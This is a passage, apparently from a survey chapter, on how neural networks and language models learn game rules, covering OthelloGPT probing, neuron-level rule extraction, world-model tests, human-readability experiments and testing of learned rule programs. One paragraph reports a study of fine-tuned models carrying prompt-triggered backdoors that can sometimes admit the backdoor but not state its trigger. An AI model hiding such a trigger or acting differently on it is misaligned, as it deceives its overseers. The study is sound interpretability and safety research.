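Neel Nanda and colleagues found the reason in 2023. They labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, rather than by colour. A black disc is "mine" on Black's turn and "theirs" on White's, so the link between colour and ownership reverses with the turn, and a weighted sum can't make that reversal. With the new labels, linear probes were over 99 per cent accurate from the fourth layer on.

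A later check suggests that the network keeps only one copy of the board that a linear probe can read. In *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT*, Singh, Wen and colleagues (2025) removed the part of the network's internal activity that their probe used and trained a new probe on what remained. The new probe was 33 per cent accurate, no better than guessing among three answers, compared with 99.4 per cent for the original.

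### Changing the board inside the network

A probe shows that information is present, but not that the network uses it. To test this, researchers change the internal board and see whether the predicted moves change with it. If $h$ is the list of numbers after a move and $w$ is the probe's direction for "D4 is mine", they replace $h$ with

$$h + \gamma w,$$

where $\gamma$ sets the strength of the change. They leave the list of moves as it was.

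For example, suppose Black opens with D3. White's legal replies are C3, C5 and E3. If an experimenter changes the black disc on D4 to white on the network's internal board, C3 is no longer legal, because it doesn't enclose anything, while D2, D6 and F4 become legal. If the network uses its internal board, its predictions should change in the same way, even though the moves it received still lead to the original position.

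Li and colleagues found that the network's predictions matched the changed board. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* stresses that this held even for boards that no legal game can produce. The network can't have memorised replies to such positions, so this is strong evidence that it works out legal moves from an internal representation of the board.

But the board is the state of the game, not its rules. The network must apply something like the flipping rule to keep its board up to date, and something like the enclosing rule to find legal moves. Probes for the board don't show what form either takes in the network. *Map Users and Mapmakers* (2026) adds that the experiments don't show whether the network could infer the rules of another game from examples.

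### Seven language models

Yuan and Søgaard repeated the training with seven language models: GPT-2, Bart, T5, Flan-T5, Llama 2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. They asked each model for the next move, and then for the next two moves. The table gives the range of error rates for versions that had no earlier training on language.

| Random games used for training | Illegal when asked for one move | Illegal when asked for two moves |
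|---|---|---|
| 2,000 | 36–74% | 71–88% |
| 20,000 | 24–38% | 63–77% |
| 200,000 | 14–21% | 44–49% |
| 2 million | 8–16% | 26–36% |
| about 24 million | under 0.1% | 3–6% |

All seven models learned to choose a legal next move almost always, but they needed an enormous number of games. Björnsson's program learned how the chess pieces move from only 50 games, but it started with the board and a list of every legal move.

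Earlier training on language didn't generally help. On real games from online play, it raised GPT-2's error rate from 5.6 to 13.6 per cent.

Yuan and Søgaard also aligned the models' internal activity and found similarities of 69 to 97 per cent, which they take as strong evidence that the models learned the same board. But the models they compared were trained on only 20,000 games and, on random games, still chose an illegal move about a quarter to a third of the time, so the similarity is weak evidence that they had learned the right rules.

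### Turning neurons into readable rules

Each layer of OthelloGPT includes 2,048 neurons, units whose activity depends on the position. In 2024 Jennifer Lin and colleagues reported that many of these neurons follow simple conditions. Roughly, one neuron in an early layer marks B4, C4 and D4 as the opponent's discs if A4 was the last move and B4 and C4 are occupied.

This condition is a useful shortcut but isn't quite a rule of Othello. A4 might be legal because it captures discs along a diagonal, while D4 is still empty. The neuron would then mark D4 wrongly unless another part of the network corrected it.

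Singh and colleagues automated the search for such conditions:

1. They recorded each neuron's activity over 6,000 games, along with the contents of every square, the last move and the discs it had flipped.
2. They fitted a decision tree, a series of yes-or-no questions that predicts how active the neuron will be. Each path through the tree asks at most four questions.
3. They kept the paths that end in high activity. Each path is a list of conditions joined by "and", and the neuron's full description joins these lists with "or".
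4. They simplified the result, so that "not theirs and not empty" became "mine".

Their tool can then find the neurons that respond to a pattern such as "C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine" (they number the rows from zero). Here, a player may move to C0 because the opponent's disc on D1 lies between C0 and the player's disc on E2.

The method worked well enough in one layer for the researchers to report a count. There, the trees accounted for more than 70 per cent of the variation in activity for 913 of the 2,048 neurons. The network still predicted legal moves accurately when the researchers replaced such neurons with the trees' outputs, but its performance dropped sharply when they removed the neurons instead.

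In a finer test, Singh and colleagues checked whether the neurons function as described. For each square, they chose two lines that could make a move there legal and switched off the neurons that matched one of them. They then compared positions where only that line made the move legal with positions where only the other line did.

| Effect on the move's probability | Legal along the chosen line | Legal along the other line |
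|---|---|---|
| Average fall | 5.7 points | 3.1 points |
| Falls below a tenth of its original value | 29% of cases | 9% of cases |
| Falls below a hundredth | 5.8% | 1.5% |
| Falls below a hundredth, excluding squares near the centre | 7.7% | 0.8% |

The neurons clearly matter more for the lines they describe. But in 71 per cent of cases the move kept more than a tenth of its probability, so other parts of the network must also help recognise the same line.

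More than half the neurons in the layer have no good description of this kind. Some may respond to patterns that a path of four questions can't fully describe, such as a line of three enclosed discs, which takes five conditions. Others may work only in groups, or contribute to calculations that don't follow simple rules.

### Three kinds of illegal move

Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026), in *From States to Dynamics*, studied what happens inside OthelloGPT when someone breaks the rules. They sorted illegal moves into three kinds: placing a disc on an occupied square, placing one on an empty square without enclosing anything, and making a move that would be legal only for the opponent.

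They took positions from 800 games and continued each with either the move actually played or an illegal one. A linear probe trained on the network's resulting activity distinguished legal from illegal moves with 89 per cent accuracy. Another probe, which classified moves as legal or as one of three kinds of illegal move, was right 78 per cent of the time, against 25 per cent for guessing. It was least accurate on occupied squares, although a person would probably find that rule the easiest.

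Training these probes requires someone who already knows the rules and can label the moves, so Cao and colleagues also built a detector that needs only a collection of legal games. It measures how far the network's internal activity shifts from one move to the next, because the shifts tend to be smaller than usual after an illegal move. Given one illegal and one legal move, the detector ranks the illegal one as more suspicious about 68 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent by chance. The figure is 76 per cent for moves that enclose nothing and 60 per cent for moves onto occupied squares.

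The overall figure rises to about 75 per cent with a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses the activity as a larger set of features, few of which are active at once. That is still too low for a reliable referee. At the threshold the researchers chose, the original detector also flagged 37 per cent of legal moves in one test set as suspicious.

The detector also can't identify which rule a move breaks. OthelloGPT was trained only on legal games, so an illegal move is also an unfamiliar one, and the detector may be responding partly to the unfamiliarity. Cao and colleagues haven't yet tested whether changing the network's activity makes it break a particular rule.

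In the same study, the researchers had OthelloGPT generate 1,000 whole games, choosing each move with the probability the network gave it, and 115 of the games contained an illegal move. That is about one illegal move in every 500 moves. The 99.99 per cent legality quoted earlier is for the network's top choice only.

### Legal moves without a coherent board

A network can nearly always make legal moves and still contain a poor model of the game. Vafa, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows and continues until the board is full. The only illegal move is to drop a disc into a full column. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes a legal move in more than 99 per cent of positions.

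They propose two stricter tests, which look several moves ahead:

- **Compression:** if two sequences of moves lead to the same position, the network should allow the same continuations after both.
- **Distinction:** if two sequences lead to different positions, the network should allow the continuations that are legal in one and illegal in the other only where they are legal.

Vafa and colleagues applied the tests to two versions of OthelloGPT from the original study, one trained on championship games and one on random games. They also replaced some of each network's moves with other legal ones and had it continue playing.

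| Test | Championship games | Random games |
|---|---|---|
| Same position, same continuations | 0% | 98% |
| Differences between positions recognised | 27% | 100% |
| Fully legal games with no moves replaced | 100% | 100% |
| Fully legal games with 1% of moves replaced at random | 66% | 99% |
| Fully legal games with 10% of moves replaced at random | 5% | 97% |

Both networks played perfectly legal games without interference, but the championship network almost always failed after a few unexpected moves led to unfamiliar positions. The random-game network, which most of the studies above used, passed every test. Vafa and colleagues' criticism therefore applies to legality as a measure but does not weaken the main evidence about OthelloGPT.

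These results suggest that random play teaches a network more of a game's structure than real play does. This fits the earlier finding that some situations are missing from records of skilled play. The amount of data may also matter, because the championship collection has about 130,000 games and the random one has over 20 million.

Their other main example shows that a successful probe can also mislead. They trained networks on directions for taxi journeys in Manhattan. Almost every turn the networks predicted was possible, and a probe could read the current intersection over 90 per cent of the time. But when the researchers drew the street map that best fitted one network's routes, it included streets running in impossible directions and flyovers that don't exist.

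### Two rule books in one network

In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained networks on both standard Othello and a variant they call NoMidFlip, in which a move flips only the two discs at the ends of an enclosed line. Enclosing one or two discs has the same effect in both games, so a list of moves can be legal in both and still lead to different boards. The training data mixed the two games without labelling them.

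This resembles the problem of the two chess books, one with en passant and one without. Until a move appears that only one game allows, the best a player can do is weigh both possibilities. The network did something similar, using nearly the same internal board for both games, with differences concentrated on the squares where the two games' rules were likely to differ. A small group of components around the fourth and fifth layers estimated which game was more likely.

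Chawla and colleagues could control this choice. They gave the network openings that fitted both games and measured the probability it gave to moves legal in only one. Without intervention, 48 per cent of that probability went to moves legal in ordinary Othello. Changing the activity of those components raised this to 68 per cent or lowered it to 1 per cent, depending on the direction of the change.

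Removing the components had little effect on ordinary play, where the total probability of legal moves fell from 99.9 to 96.4 per cent. But the probability of moves that were legal only in the wrong game rose about a hundredfold, from 0.01 to 1.15 per cent. The researchers warn that a network's behaviour where two sets of rules agree reveals little about how it handles the rare cases where they conflict.

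The network didn't always keep both possibilities open. In another variant, discs can disappear from the board, and random games rarely look like ordinary Othello for more than a few moves. When a long list of moves did fit both games, the network treated the game as ordinary Othello. A probe could then read the ordinary board with about 99 per cent accuracy, but the variant's board with only 67 per cent.

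These experiments locate the components of a network that select between two sets of rules. The researchers wrote both sets themselves, so they knew what to look for, and the components are not a statement of either set.

### Asking the network

OthelloGPT can output only moves, so it cannot state the rules. A language model that already writes English could, in principle, learn a rule from examples and then describe it. Treutlein, Choi and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Connecting the Dots*. They fine-tuned language models on pairs of inputs and outputs from a mathematical function, without ever including its definition in the training examples.

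After training, the models could write a definition of the function and calculate its inverse with no examples in the prompt. In another test, the training examples gave only the distances from an unnamed city to known ones, and the model could name the city as Paris. The models could answer without writing out any working first, so they were putting into words something that training had stored in their weights.

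The ability was unreliable, especially for smaller models and more complex patterns. The hidden facts were also much simpler than the rules of a game. A mathematical function has one input and one output, while the rules of Othello involve 64 squares, eight directions and a board that changes after every move. A model can also find a good definition of a hidden function more easily if its ordinary training data included similar functions.

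Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) extended the idea from functions to behaviour in *Tell me about yourself*. They fine-tuned models on examples of risky financial choices, and the models then described themselves as risk-seeking, although no training example had described them that way. Some models also had a backdoor, meaning that they behaved differently when a particular trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that they had a backdoor, but by default they couldn't state its trigger. The equivalent in a game would be a model that could report that a special capture exists but not when it is legal.

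A model's description of its own rule also needs checking, because the description may fit a familiar rule that differs only in rare cases from the one the model learned.

### Many local conditions and one general rule

The neuron descriptions are readable, but they are much less general than the two sentences a person would use, because each refers to particular squares. A complete account of legal moves in this style would have to list every possible combination of playable square, direction and number of enclosed discs, which makes 960 separate lines on an Othello board. The person's rule covers all of them with the words "straight line", much as the Connect Four description defines a line only once.

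The trees don't connect these cases, so a reader who sees the condition for C0, D1 and E2 has to notice that conditions elsewhere on the board have the same form. Richens and colleagues' theorem doesn't help with this, since the information it guarantees need not take a compact form.

*A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* offers an explanation for this kind of patchwork. Training changes the weights in small steps, so it can reach a collection of local solutions before it reaches a general one. Once the collection works well enough, training puts little pressure on the network to replace it.

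Networks can sometimes find a general method. The same work describes a network that learned to add two numbers and keep the remainder after dividing by 113. It trained on 60 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs. At first it got nearly all of those pairs right but did poorly on the rest, as if it had memorised the answers. Much later in training, its accuracy on the unseen pairs rose sharply to almost 100 per cent. The training method penalised large weights, which favours simpler solutions. Without that penalty, such a network can go on memorising indefinitely.

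Even then, the network's method was unlike the addition people learn at school. Nanda and colleagues analysed a similar network in 2023 and found that it turned the numbers into rotations and combined them. The network had a general rule, but researchers needed a detailed analysis to recognise it as addition.

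## Experiments with human readers of learned rules

In 1988 the artificial intelligence researcher Donald Michie proposed three grades of machine learning. A weak learner makes better predictions as it gets more data. A strong learner also expresses what it has learned in symbols, such as logical rules. An ultra-strong learner teaches those rules to a person, who then does better than someone who has only studied the data.

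Researchers can check for the weak grade with test data and for the strong grade by looking at a program's output. Only the ultra-strong grade requires an experiment on people, because it depends on what they can do after reading the rules. *Learning to Play* (2026) puts most modern machine learning in the weak grade, including DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo. Inductive logic programming systems reach the strong grade because they print their rules. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) argues that the way to find out whether such rules are comprehensible is to see whether people can use them correctly.

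### Family trees and invented chemistry

In *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning* (2018), Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues based their test on school reading comprehension. They define a program's comprehensibility as how accurately, on average, people classify new cases after briefly studying the program.

Their first experiment had 78 cognitive science students, all of whom had taken a course in Prolog. The students read four short programs, each defining a family relation under a meaningless name. With its variables renamed, the one for "grandparent" reads:

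```
p(A,C)  :- p1(A,B), p1(B,C).
p1(A,B) :- father(A,B).
p1(A,B) :- mother(A,B).
```

Here `p1` means "parent". Some versions left out this extra concept and listed every combination of father and mother instead. Some also replaced "father" and "mother" with codes. Students answered seven questions about each program, such as whether `p` holds between two given people, and suggested a meaningful name for the relation.

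| Relation | Students who named it correctly | Their average score (of 7) | Average score of those who named it wrongly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grandfather | 28 of 78 | 6.68 | 5.15 |
| Grandparent | 50 of 78 | 6.56 | 5.04 |
| Great-grandparent | 54 of 78 | 6.76 | 5.78 |
| Ancestor | 32 of 78 | 5.75 | 3.08 |

The program for "ancestor" has only four rules, but it was the hardest to use because one of them refers back to the relation it defines: an ancestor is a parent, or a parent of an ancestor.

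Students who recognised a relation scored higher, but asking them to name it before answering the questions didn't help. The extra concept made no general difference either. The only sign that it helped was for "great-grandparent", where the concept cuts eight rules to three, and only among students who saw codes and named the relation last. This effect was not statistically significant (p = 0.09).

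The second experiment tested for ultra-strong learning. Muggleton and colleagues disguised "grandparent" as a rule about reactions between invented chemicals, and gave 22 students positive and negative examples. Only one worked out the rule. The other 21 averaged 1.76 out of 7 on new cases. After reading the rules that Metagol learned from the same examples, they averaged 5.24, a gain of about 1.7 standard deviations. Practice can't explain most of the gain, because another 21 students who saw the rules from the start averaged 4.33.

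The unaided score is surprisingly low. Five of the seven questions had yes-or-no answers, so guessing on those alone would earn 2.5 points on average. Some students probably chose not to answer, and part of the gain may have come from students being more willing to answer once they had a rule. The participants could already read Prolog, so the result doesn't show that the rules would help people who can't.

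### A disguised game of noughts and crosses

In *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020) moved from family relations to a game and found that learned rules can also make people perform worse. They first taught ordinary noughts and crosses (tic-tac-toe) to three groups, with no consistent effect. Many of the adults already played well, which left little room for improvement.

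They therefore designed the Island Game, a disguised version of noughts and crosses. The nine squares become nine territories on three islands, each marked with one or more resources. A player wins by holding a whole island or three territories with the same resource. Participants learned these rules at the start, so the experiment tested how well they could learn a strategy.

MIPlain, a program based on Metagol, learned rules for when a position can be won in one, two or three moves. The researchers turned these rules into short texts and pictures. In the table, a "pair" means two of the three territories needed for a win, with the third still free.

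| Position | Learned strategy, in words | Lines of logic | Effect of the explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Win in one move | Complete an island or a set of resources | 1 | No clear difference |
| Win in two moves | Get two pairs and leave the opponent with none | 2 | Better choices (p = 0.028) |
| Win in three moves | Get one pair, such that after the opponent blocks it you can still win in two | 7 | Worse choices (p = 0.005) |

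These results come from 58 workers on Amazon's crowdsourcing site Mechanical Turk. The researchers chose them from a group of 90 because their scores on the first test were neither very high nor very low. Everyone chose moves in 15 positions, practised on nine more, and then took a second test with rotated and flipped versions of the first 15. During practice, all participants found out which moves were right, but only half saw the explanations.

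The p-values give the chance of a difference at least this large if the explanations had no effect, but they don't measure the size of the effect. The evidence of harm is stronger than the evidence of benefit. Only the harm remains significant if we divide the usual threshold of 0.05 by three to correct for the three comparisons. A separate student sample, with seven people in one group and two in the other, was too small to settle the question.

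Ai and colleagues explain the pattern with what they call a cognitive window. An explanation helps only if it meets two conditions. Applying it must take less mental work than solving the problem directly, which isn't the case for a win in one move. The explanation must also be simple enough to learn. To measure this, they treat the learner as someone searching through possible programs, and estimate the number of programs as

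$$m^{n}\,p^{(1+j)n},$$

where $n$ is the number of rules, $m$ the number of templates a rule can follow, $p$ the number of basic concepts and $j$ the most conditions a rule can have. In the Island Game, $m=4$, $p=2$ and $j=2$, so the formula reduces to $32^n$. That gives 1,024 possible programs for a win in two moves and about 34 billion for a win in three.

The researchers estimated from participants' written descriptions of their strategies that the crowdworkers could manage about two rules and the students about four. But these limits come from the same experiment as the evidence of harm, so the evidence doesn't test them independently. *Explanatory machine learning for sequential human teaching* (2022) traces the general idea to Michie, who wrote of a "human window" of programs that require neither too much memory nor too much calculation.

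The written answers also show that people can choose the right move without fully describing the strategy behind it. Students who had seen the explanations described 19 of their moves in positions they could win in three moves. Of these, 14 were the right move, but none of the 19 descriptions included all the relevant concepts in the right order. The researchers chose to ask about moves that people got wrong or hesitated over, so the students might have described their easier choices better.

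### Teaching grandmasters without written rules

A machine can sometimes improve people's play without giving them written rules. In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (preprint 2023; *PNAS* 2025), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for chess ideas in AlphaZero's internal activity. They kept the ideas that seemed absent from human games and that they could teach to another program.

Four grandmasters tried to find AlphaZero's move in positions that illustrated the ideas. They then studied AlphaZero's moves and calculations for those positions and took a second test with new positions. In the preprint, their scores rose from 0 to 42 per cent, from 33 to 58, from 25 to 42 and from 38 to 44. Each test had only 12 or 16 positions, so the gains were five, three, two and one position. The study had no comparison group, and the second set of positions may have been easier for some players.

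In one position, most players would have captured a pawn or piece with a rook, but AlphaZero moved its queen back to regroup on the other side of the board. The rules of chess allow both moves, so a grandmaster who learns from this example learns strategy rather than rules. The ideas were also never written down as rules, so AlphaZero improved human play without reaching Michie's strong grade. Better play after a lesson is therefore weak evidence that a machine can state what it has learned.

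### Explanations written by language models

In the Island Game, people had to turn the learned logic into plain English. Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) used language models for this in *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*. The learned strategy for finding a fault in an electrical circuit was to choose the test that splits the possible faults most evenly. Two models described the logic programs, and a third combined their descriptions into an explanation.

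The researchers analysed results from 144 people. Of these, 40 learned from practice alone, 62 also read the models' explanations, and 42 read short explanations by experts. The participants then chose tests for circuits and for two related problems, finding a blockage in water pipes and finding a number in an ordered list. The three groups did not differ significantly on any of these problems.

The experts' explanations may have helped people who did well on their first question. In this group, people who read the experts' version scored about 1.1 standard deviations higher on circuits than those who only practised, while people who read the models' version did no better than the practice-only group. The researchers treat this comparison as exploratory because their main analysis had found no effect.

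The experts' texts were short and focused on the decision to make, while the models' texts were longer and more elaborate. Language models acting as judges gave higher scores to the longer style, and they rated new explanations of the Island Game above the human-written ones from the earlier experiment. Some of the circuit explanations they scored highly contained a serious error, which the researchers noticed and removed before the trial.

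The explanations came from models such as DeepSeek R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and current models may write better ones. But the problem with the judges suggests that a language model's evaluation can't replace a test on human readers. Translating rules into English can also introduce mistakes, even when the logic is right.

### Judging robot plans from formal rules

Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023), in *STL*, tested how well people can check whether a set of rules guarantees a result, which is harder than using a rule. The study had 62 adults, 13 of whom knew formal methods, the mathematical techniques for specifying and checking systems. Each person judged 30 cases from a game of capture the flag on a grid. The blue robot has to take a flag and bring it home without running into the red robots, which stand still.

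A specification in signal temporal logic limits the paths that the robot may take. A simple invented example is

$$\mathbf{G}_{[0,30]}(\text{distance to red} > 1)\ \land\ \mathbf{F}_{[0,20]}(\text{at the flag}).$$

$\mathbf{G}$ means "at every step in this period" and $\mathbf{F}$ means "at some step in this period", so the robot must stay more than one square from red for 30 steps and reach the flag within 20. This doesn't guarantee a win, because the robot could stop at the flag and never bring it home. A reader who pictures one successful path might miss this fault.

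Participants saw each specification as a formula, as indented English text or as a decision tree. They had to decide whether every permitted path would win, some permitted path could lose, or no path could meet the specification. On average they were right 45 per cent of the time, with a standard deviation of 20 points. Half of the specifications guaranteed a win, so someone who always chose that answer would have scored about 50 per cent.

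Participants leaned towards approval. They were right more often than not when a specification guaranteed a win, but usually wrong when it allowed a loss. Both effects were large, at 0.8 and 1.1 standard deviations. Siu and colleagues suggest that participants may have stopped looking once they found one winning path.

Most people preferred the English text, but the format had no significant effect on accuracy. Familiarity with formal methods correlated only modestly with score (0.28), and the experts were about equally confident whether they were right or wrong.

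In simpler tasks, the format of rules has affected how well people understand them. Muggleton and colleagues describe a 2016 study that compared separate if–then rules with a chain in which each rule applies only if the earlier ones don't. People who read the separate rules described them three times as accurately as people who read the chain. Game programs often contain such chains, so a GDL description might be easier to read than Python code in this respect, but this would need testing.

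Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a follow-up also called *STL*, tried to make readers look for failures. One group had to draw three permitted winning paths before approving a specification, or one permitted losing path before rejecting it. Another group did the same, with software checking that the paths met the specification. A third group answered without drawing paths. Across all 55 participants, accuracy averaged 65 per cent, and the groups didn't differ significantly. This study offered two possible answers instead of three, so guessing would score 50 per cent and the higher figure isn't evidence of better reading.

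In both studies, readers had to consider every path the robot might take. Their low scores show that people can understand each line of a specification and still miss what it allows. People may be able to read learned rules, though, since predicting the result of one move from a game's rules should be easier than considering every path.

### Measuring readability

Developers often infer that a program's rules are readable from the form they are written in. Siu and colleagues found 25 papers from 2012 to 2022 that claimed this kind of benefit for temporal logic, and none had tested it on people other than the authors. Evans, Hernández-Orallo and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating the Apperception Engine*, call the engine's theories "human-readable and hence verifiable", but concede that large learned programs with many invented concepts are less readable. Krishnan, Potts and colleagues (2026),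 in *Learning Explainable Representations of Complex Game-playing Strategies*, use a modified version of Popper to learn chess tactics as logical rules, but leave whether players can understand them to future work.

The scores reported earlier for ARC-AGI-3 agents such as Twin and Tycho measure how well an agent plays or how well its program predicts, not whether a person could follow the program. Researchers could test this by giving people the learned rules and measuring how long readers take to understand them, how well readers predict new cases, and how often readers find a mistake deliberately added to the rules.

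Reading time is the easiest of these to record, but by itself it is a weak measure of understanding. In the family-tree experiment, students who took longer tended to score lower, but the correlation was −0.38, so time accounted for only about 14 per cent of the variation in scores. A reader may also finish quickly because they have misunderstood, so the time taken by people who then answer correctly is more useful.

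For prediction, a researcher can show readers a position and a move, and ask whether the move is legal and what happens next. The questions should cover every rule, including rare ones such as en passant. A second group should see only the records of play. Ai and colleagues define the effect of an explanation as

$$\text{average score with the rules} - \text{average score with the examples alone},$$

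which is negative when the rules do harm. The game also needs to be new or, like the Island Game, well disguised.

To test whether readers notice errors, a researcher can change one rule in half the copies of the rules, for example by giving both players a point for a draw in rock-paper-scissors. Readers then decide whether their copy is correct and, if not, point to the faulty line. Because people tend to approve what they read, overall accuracy can be misleading. A reader who approves 90 per cent of the correct copies and catches 30 per cent of the faulty ones is right 60 per cent of the time but misses most of the errors.

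Readers also need something to check the rules against. If they don't know the game and have just the written rules, they can catch only contradictions, such as the Minesweeper rule that no board could satisfy. Records of play let them catch more errors, and a working copy of the game lets them try moves that the records leave out.

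## Tests and proofs applied to learned rules

Software can check learned rules without relying on how carefully a person reads them. A test covers only the situations in its sample, while a proof can cover every possible sequence of moves but assumes that the rules are right.

### A perfect test score with a rule missing

Researchers often measure transition accuracy on random games because these are easy to generate. Aguilar Martín designed a game to test whether a program can score 100 per cent on such a test and still play badly. The game adds a tie-break to a small version of chess from Lehrach and colleagues' work, which is played on a five-by-five board and won by capturing the enemy general. If both generals are alive after 100 moves, the player with more pieces wins, whereas the original game would end in a draw.

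The tie-break decided 76 of 3,000 random games (about 2.5 per cent). Competent players (planners that search ahead) reach the 100-move limit more often, and Aguilar Martín estimates that the tie-break decides about half of their games. That estimate may be too high, since only 43 and 28 per cent of competent games lasted 100 moves in two other measurements in the same study. Either way, the tie-break decides a much larger share of competent games than of random ones.

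To isolate the effect of the missing rule, Aguilar Martín wrote a program by hand that was exact except for the tie-break. A planner using this program played 2,400 games against the same planner using the true rules. In a second experiment, the language model GPT-5.4-mini wrote the programs from an English description and a sample of random games. In the table, a draw counts as half a win, and the play cost is the drop in win rate compared with a planner that has the true rules.

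| Program | Author | Win rate | Play cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| True rules | – | 0.495 | – |
| Tie-break missing | Aguilar Martín | 0.404 | 0.091 |
| Tie-break missing | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.345 | 0.154 |
| Tie-break included | GPT-5.4-mini | 0.471 | 0.024 |

The language model wrote 20 programs from the description without the tie-break, and nine of them passed the transition test. The test rejected the program whenever the sample included a game that the tie-break had decided, which happened in ten runs. The remaining program got the basic game wrong. The nine that passed performed worse than the hand-written program, perhaps because they had other small faults.

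Accuracy on positions from competent play would also have given little sign of the fault. The faulty programs were still correct on at least 98 per cent of the positions their own planner visited, because few of those positions were at the move limit with unequal pieces. But the errors were about who had won, and a planner gains nothing by protecting a lead in pieces when the program predicts a draw.

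Random tests are more reliable for some games. In Connect Four, Aguilar Martín tried adding several rules, and each one that strongly affected competent play also decided at least 12 per cent of random games, so a test of 40 random games would almost certainly include one decided by the added rule. Tic-tac-toe is small enough to check completely, and a program written by a language model made no errors that could affect play across all 5,478 reachable positions and 16,167 transitions.

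### The expected cost of a missed rule

Aguilar Martín combines the rarity of a rule with its importance in one formula:

$$\text{danger} = \text{play cost} \times (1-r)^N.$$

Here $r$ is the share of random games that reveal the rule, and $(1-r)^N$ is the chance, derived earlier, that $N$ independent games all miss it. The danger is the average loss in win rate from relying on the test. For the tie-break, $r$ is 0.0253:

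| Random games in the test | Chance of missing the rule | Danger, play cost 0.091 | Danger, play cost 0.154 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 60% | 0.055 | 0.092 |
| 40 | 36% | 0.033 | 0.055 |
| 100 | 8% | 0.007 | 0.012 |
| 200 | 0.6% | 0.0005 | 0.0009 |

With 20 games, for example, the test misses the rule 60 per cent of the time. Each miss lowers the win rate by 9.1 percentage points, so the average drop is about 5.5 points. With 100 games, the average drop is about 0.7 points.

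The formula treats the play cost as fixed while the rarity varies. Aguilar Martín tested this assumption by raising the move limit from 30 to 100. The share of random games that reached the limit fell from 44 to 7 per cent, while the share of competent games stayed between 18 and 28 per cent. Random tests became less likely to find the rule, but competent players still needed it about as often. This might not hold for another game or planner. Someone learning an unknown game also can't calculate the danger in advance, because they don't know the rarity or play cost of a rule they have never seen.

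However, errors in the program can worsen play by no more than the chance that the planner consults the faulty part. Imagine two games with the same random choices, one planned with the true rules and the other with the faulty program. The games stay identical until the planner first looks up something on which the rules and the program disagree, and if it never does, the results are the same. A useful test should therefore cover the positions a planner looks up during its search, including those that never arise on the board.

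Planning can even lead an agent directly to an error in its model. *An Omitted Mode Is a Rare Rule* (Aguilar Martín, 2026) gives an example in which a simulated cart can collect a small reward on the left or a large one on the right, but a wall blocks the way to the large one. A model that omits the wall predicts that the cart will pass straight through, so the planner drives right in every run and the cart gets stuck against the wall.

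A program with no errors avoids this problem. In a small task from *World-Time Compute with Verified Code World Models* (2026), a planner scored 7.5 both with an exact program and with the real environment, while random actions scored 3.8. When a language model predicted each next state instead, the planner scored 0. The software treated replies it couldn't read as predictions of no change, which may explain some of that failure.

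### Whether examples can supply the missing rule

Aguilar Martín tried to teach the missing rule by showing two sizes of GPT-5.4 several kinds of example from games in which it applies, including 54 real transitions that involved the tie-break. Given those transitions, both models wrote programs that reached 95.9 per cent accuracy after repairs, but neither program contained the rule. When the English description included the tie-break, the smaller model coded it correctly at the first attempt, so writing the code was not the difficulty.

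In a larger experiment, the models wrote 120 programs. They started with samples of 40, 120 or 200 games and received new games after each failed test. None of the programs contained the tie-break. Aguilar Martín later found that the software had cut error messages short and never printed the expected results, so the models had hardly seen the relevant evidence. With complete error messages, the models wrote another 12 programs, which also lacked the tie-break, although nine of them were right about almost everything else.

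The description also defined a game that reached the limit as a draw, which gave the models a reason to ignore the evidence. In a small test, Claude Sonnet identified the conflicting results but kept the draw because it matched the written rules. The experiment therefore partly measures whether a model follows written rules when the data contradict them. The ARC-AGI-3 agents described earlier receive no written rules and infer many rules from play.

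The later study limits the finding further. When the sample included collisions with the simulated wall, GPT-5 models wrote the missing wall rule exactly in 105 of 111 attempts. They failed in all 156 attempts at a two-dimensional version, in which an object stops when it enters a certain region. When the prompt gave the region's shape and location, the model worked out the missing number in all 20 trials. When the prompt gave only the shape, the model failed in all 20, although the evidence was often sufficient, since a short curve-fitting program recovered the region from 12 of the same 20 samples.

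### Hidden information and the game Beacon

A transition test can't detect a mistake about what players can see. Each transition records the full state before and after a move, including any hidden cards, but not what each player knows. Aguilar Martín demonstrated this with a version of tic-tac-toe in which neither player can see the centre square, even after someone has played there. A language model wrote one program with this rule in its instructions and one without it.

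| Test | Rule included | Rule left out |
|---|---|---|
| Transitions correct | 100% | 100% |
| Players' views correct | 100% | 2% |
| Possible hidden states correct | 100% | 18% |

The last two rows come from separate tests of what each player sees and what that player can infer. Even these tests can miss a rare error if they use only random games. Aguilar Martín built the game Beacon by hand, along with a faulty model of it, to show how badly testing on random games can fail.

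In Beacon, each player has a hidden type, 0 or 1. The players take turns until each has made eight moves. At every turn, one of two moves is safe and the other loses at once. Which move is safe depends on the player's own type, so a competent player always survives. Each safe move also reveals that player's type to the opponent. In the final round, each player guesses the other's type. If only one player guesses right, that player wins.

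The faulty model infers the opponent's type correctly until the final round, when it gives the opposite answer. A random player survives eight moves with probability 1/256, so two random players reach the final round about once in 65,536 games. A test of 2,000 random games made 8,156 checks and found no errors. A planner using the faulty model lost all 1,200 of its games, while two planners with the correct model always drew.

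Aguilar Martín next replaced one of the 2,000 random games with a game between competent players. That game exposed four errors, and the model failed the test. A search that examined the game's deepest positions first also found the error, after expanding only 17 positions. But Beacon is unusually easy to search, because every unsafe move ends the game and leaves only one branch to follow.

Passing a test also guarantees more if the test includes games played competently. Suppose the program makes no errors in 8,000 new test games, half of them random and half played by a competent planner. We can then be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one in 1,300 games by that planner would reveal an error. This requires new test games, but most of Aguilar Martín's experiments tested the program on the same games the language model had used to write it.

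In Beacon, the competent game came from a planner that already had the true rules. Someone learning an unfamiliar game has no such planner, but they could record strong human players or test the program on games their own agent plays. However, an agent with faulty rules may avoid the positions that would expose the faults.

### Rules formal enough for proof

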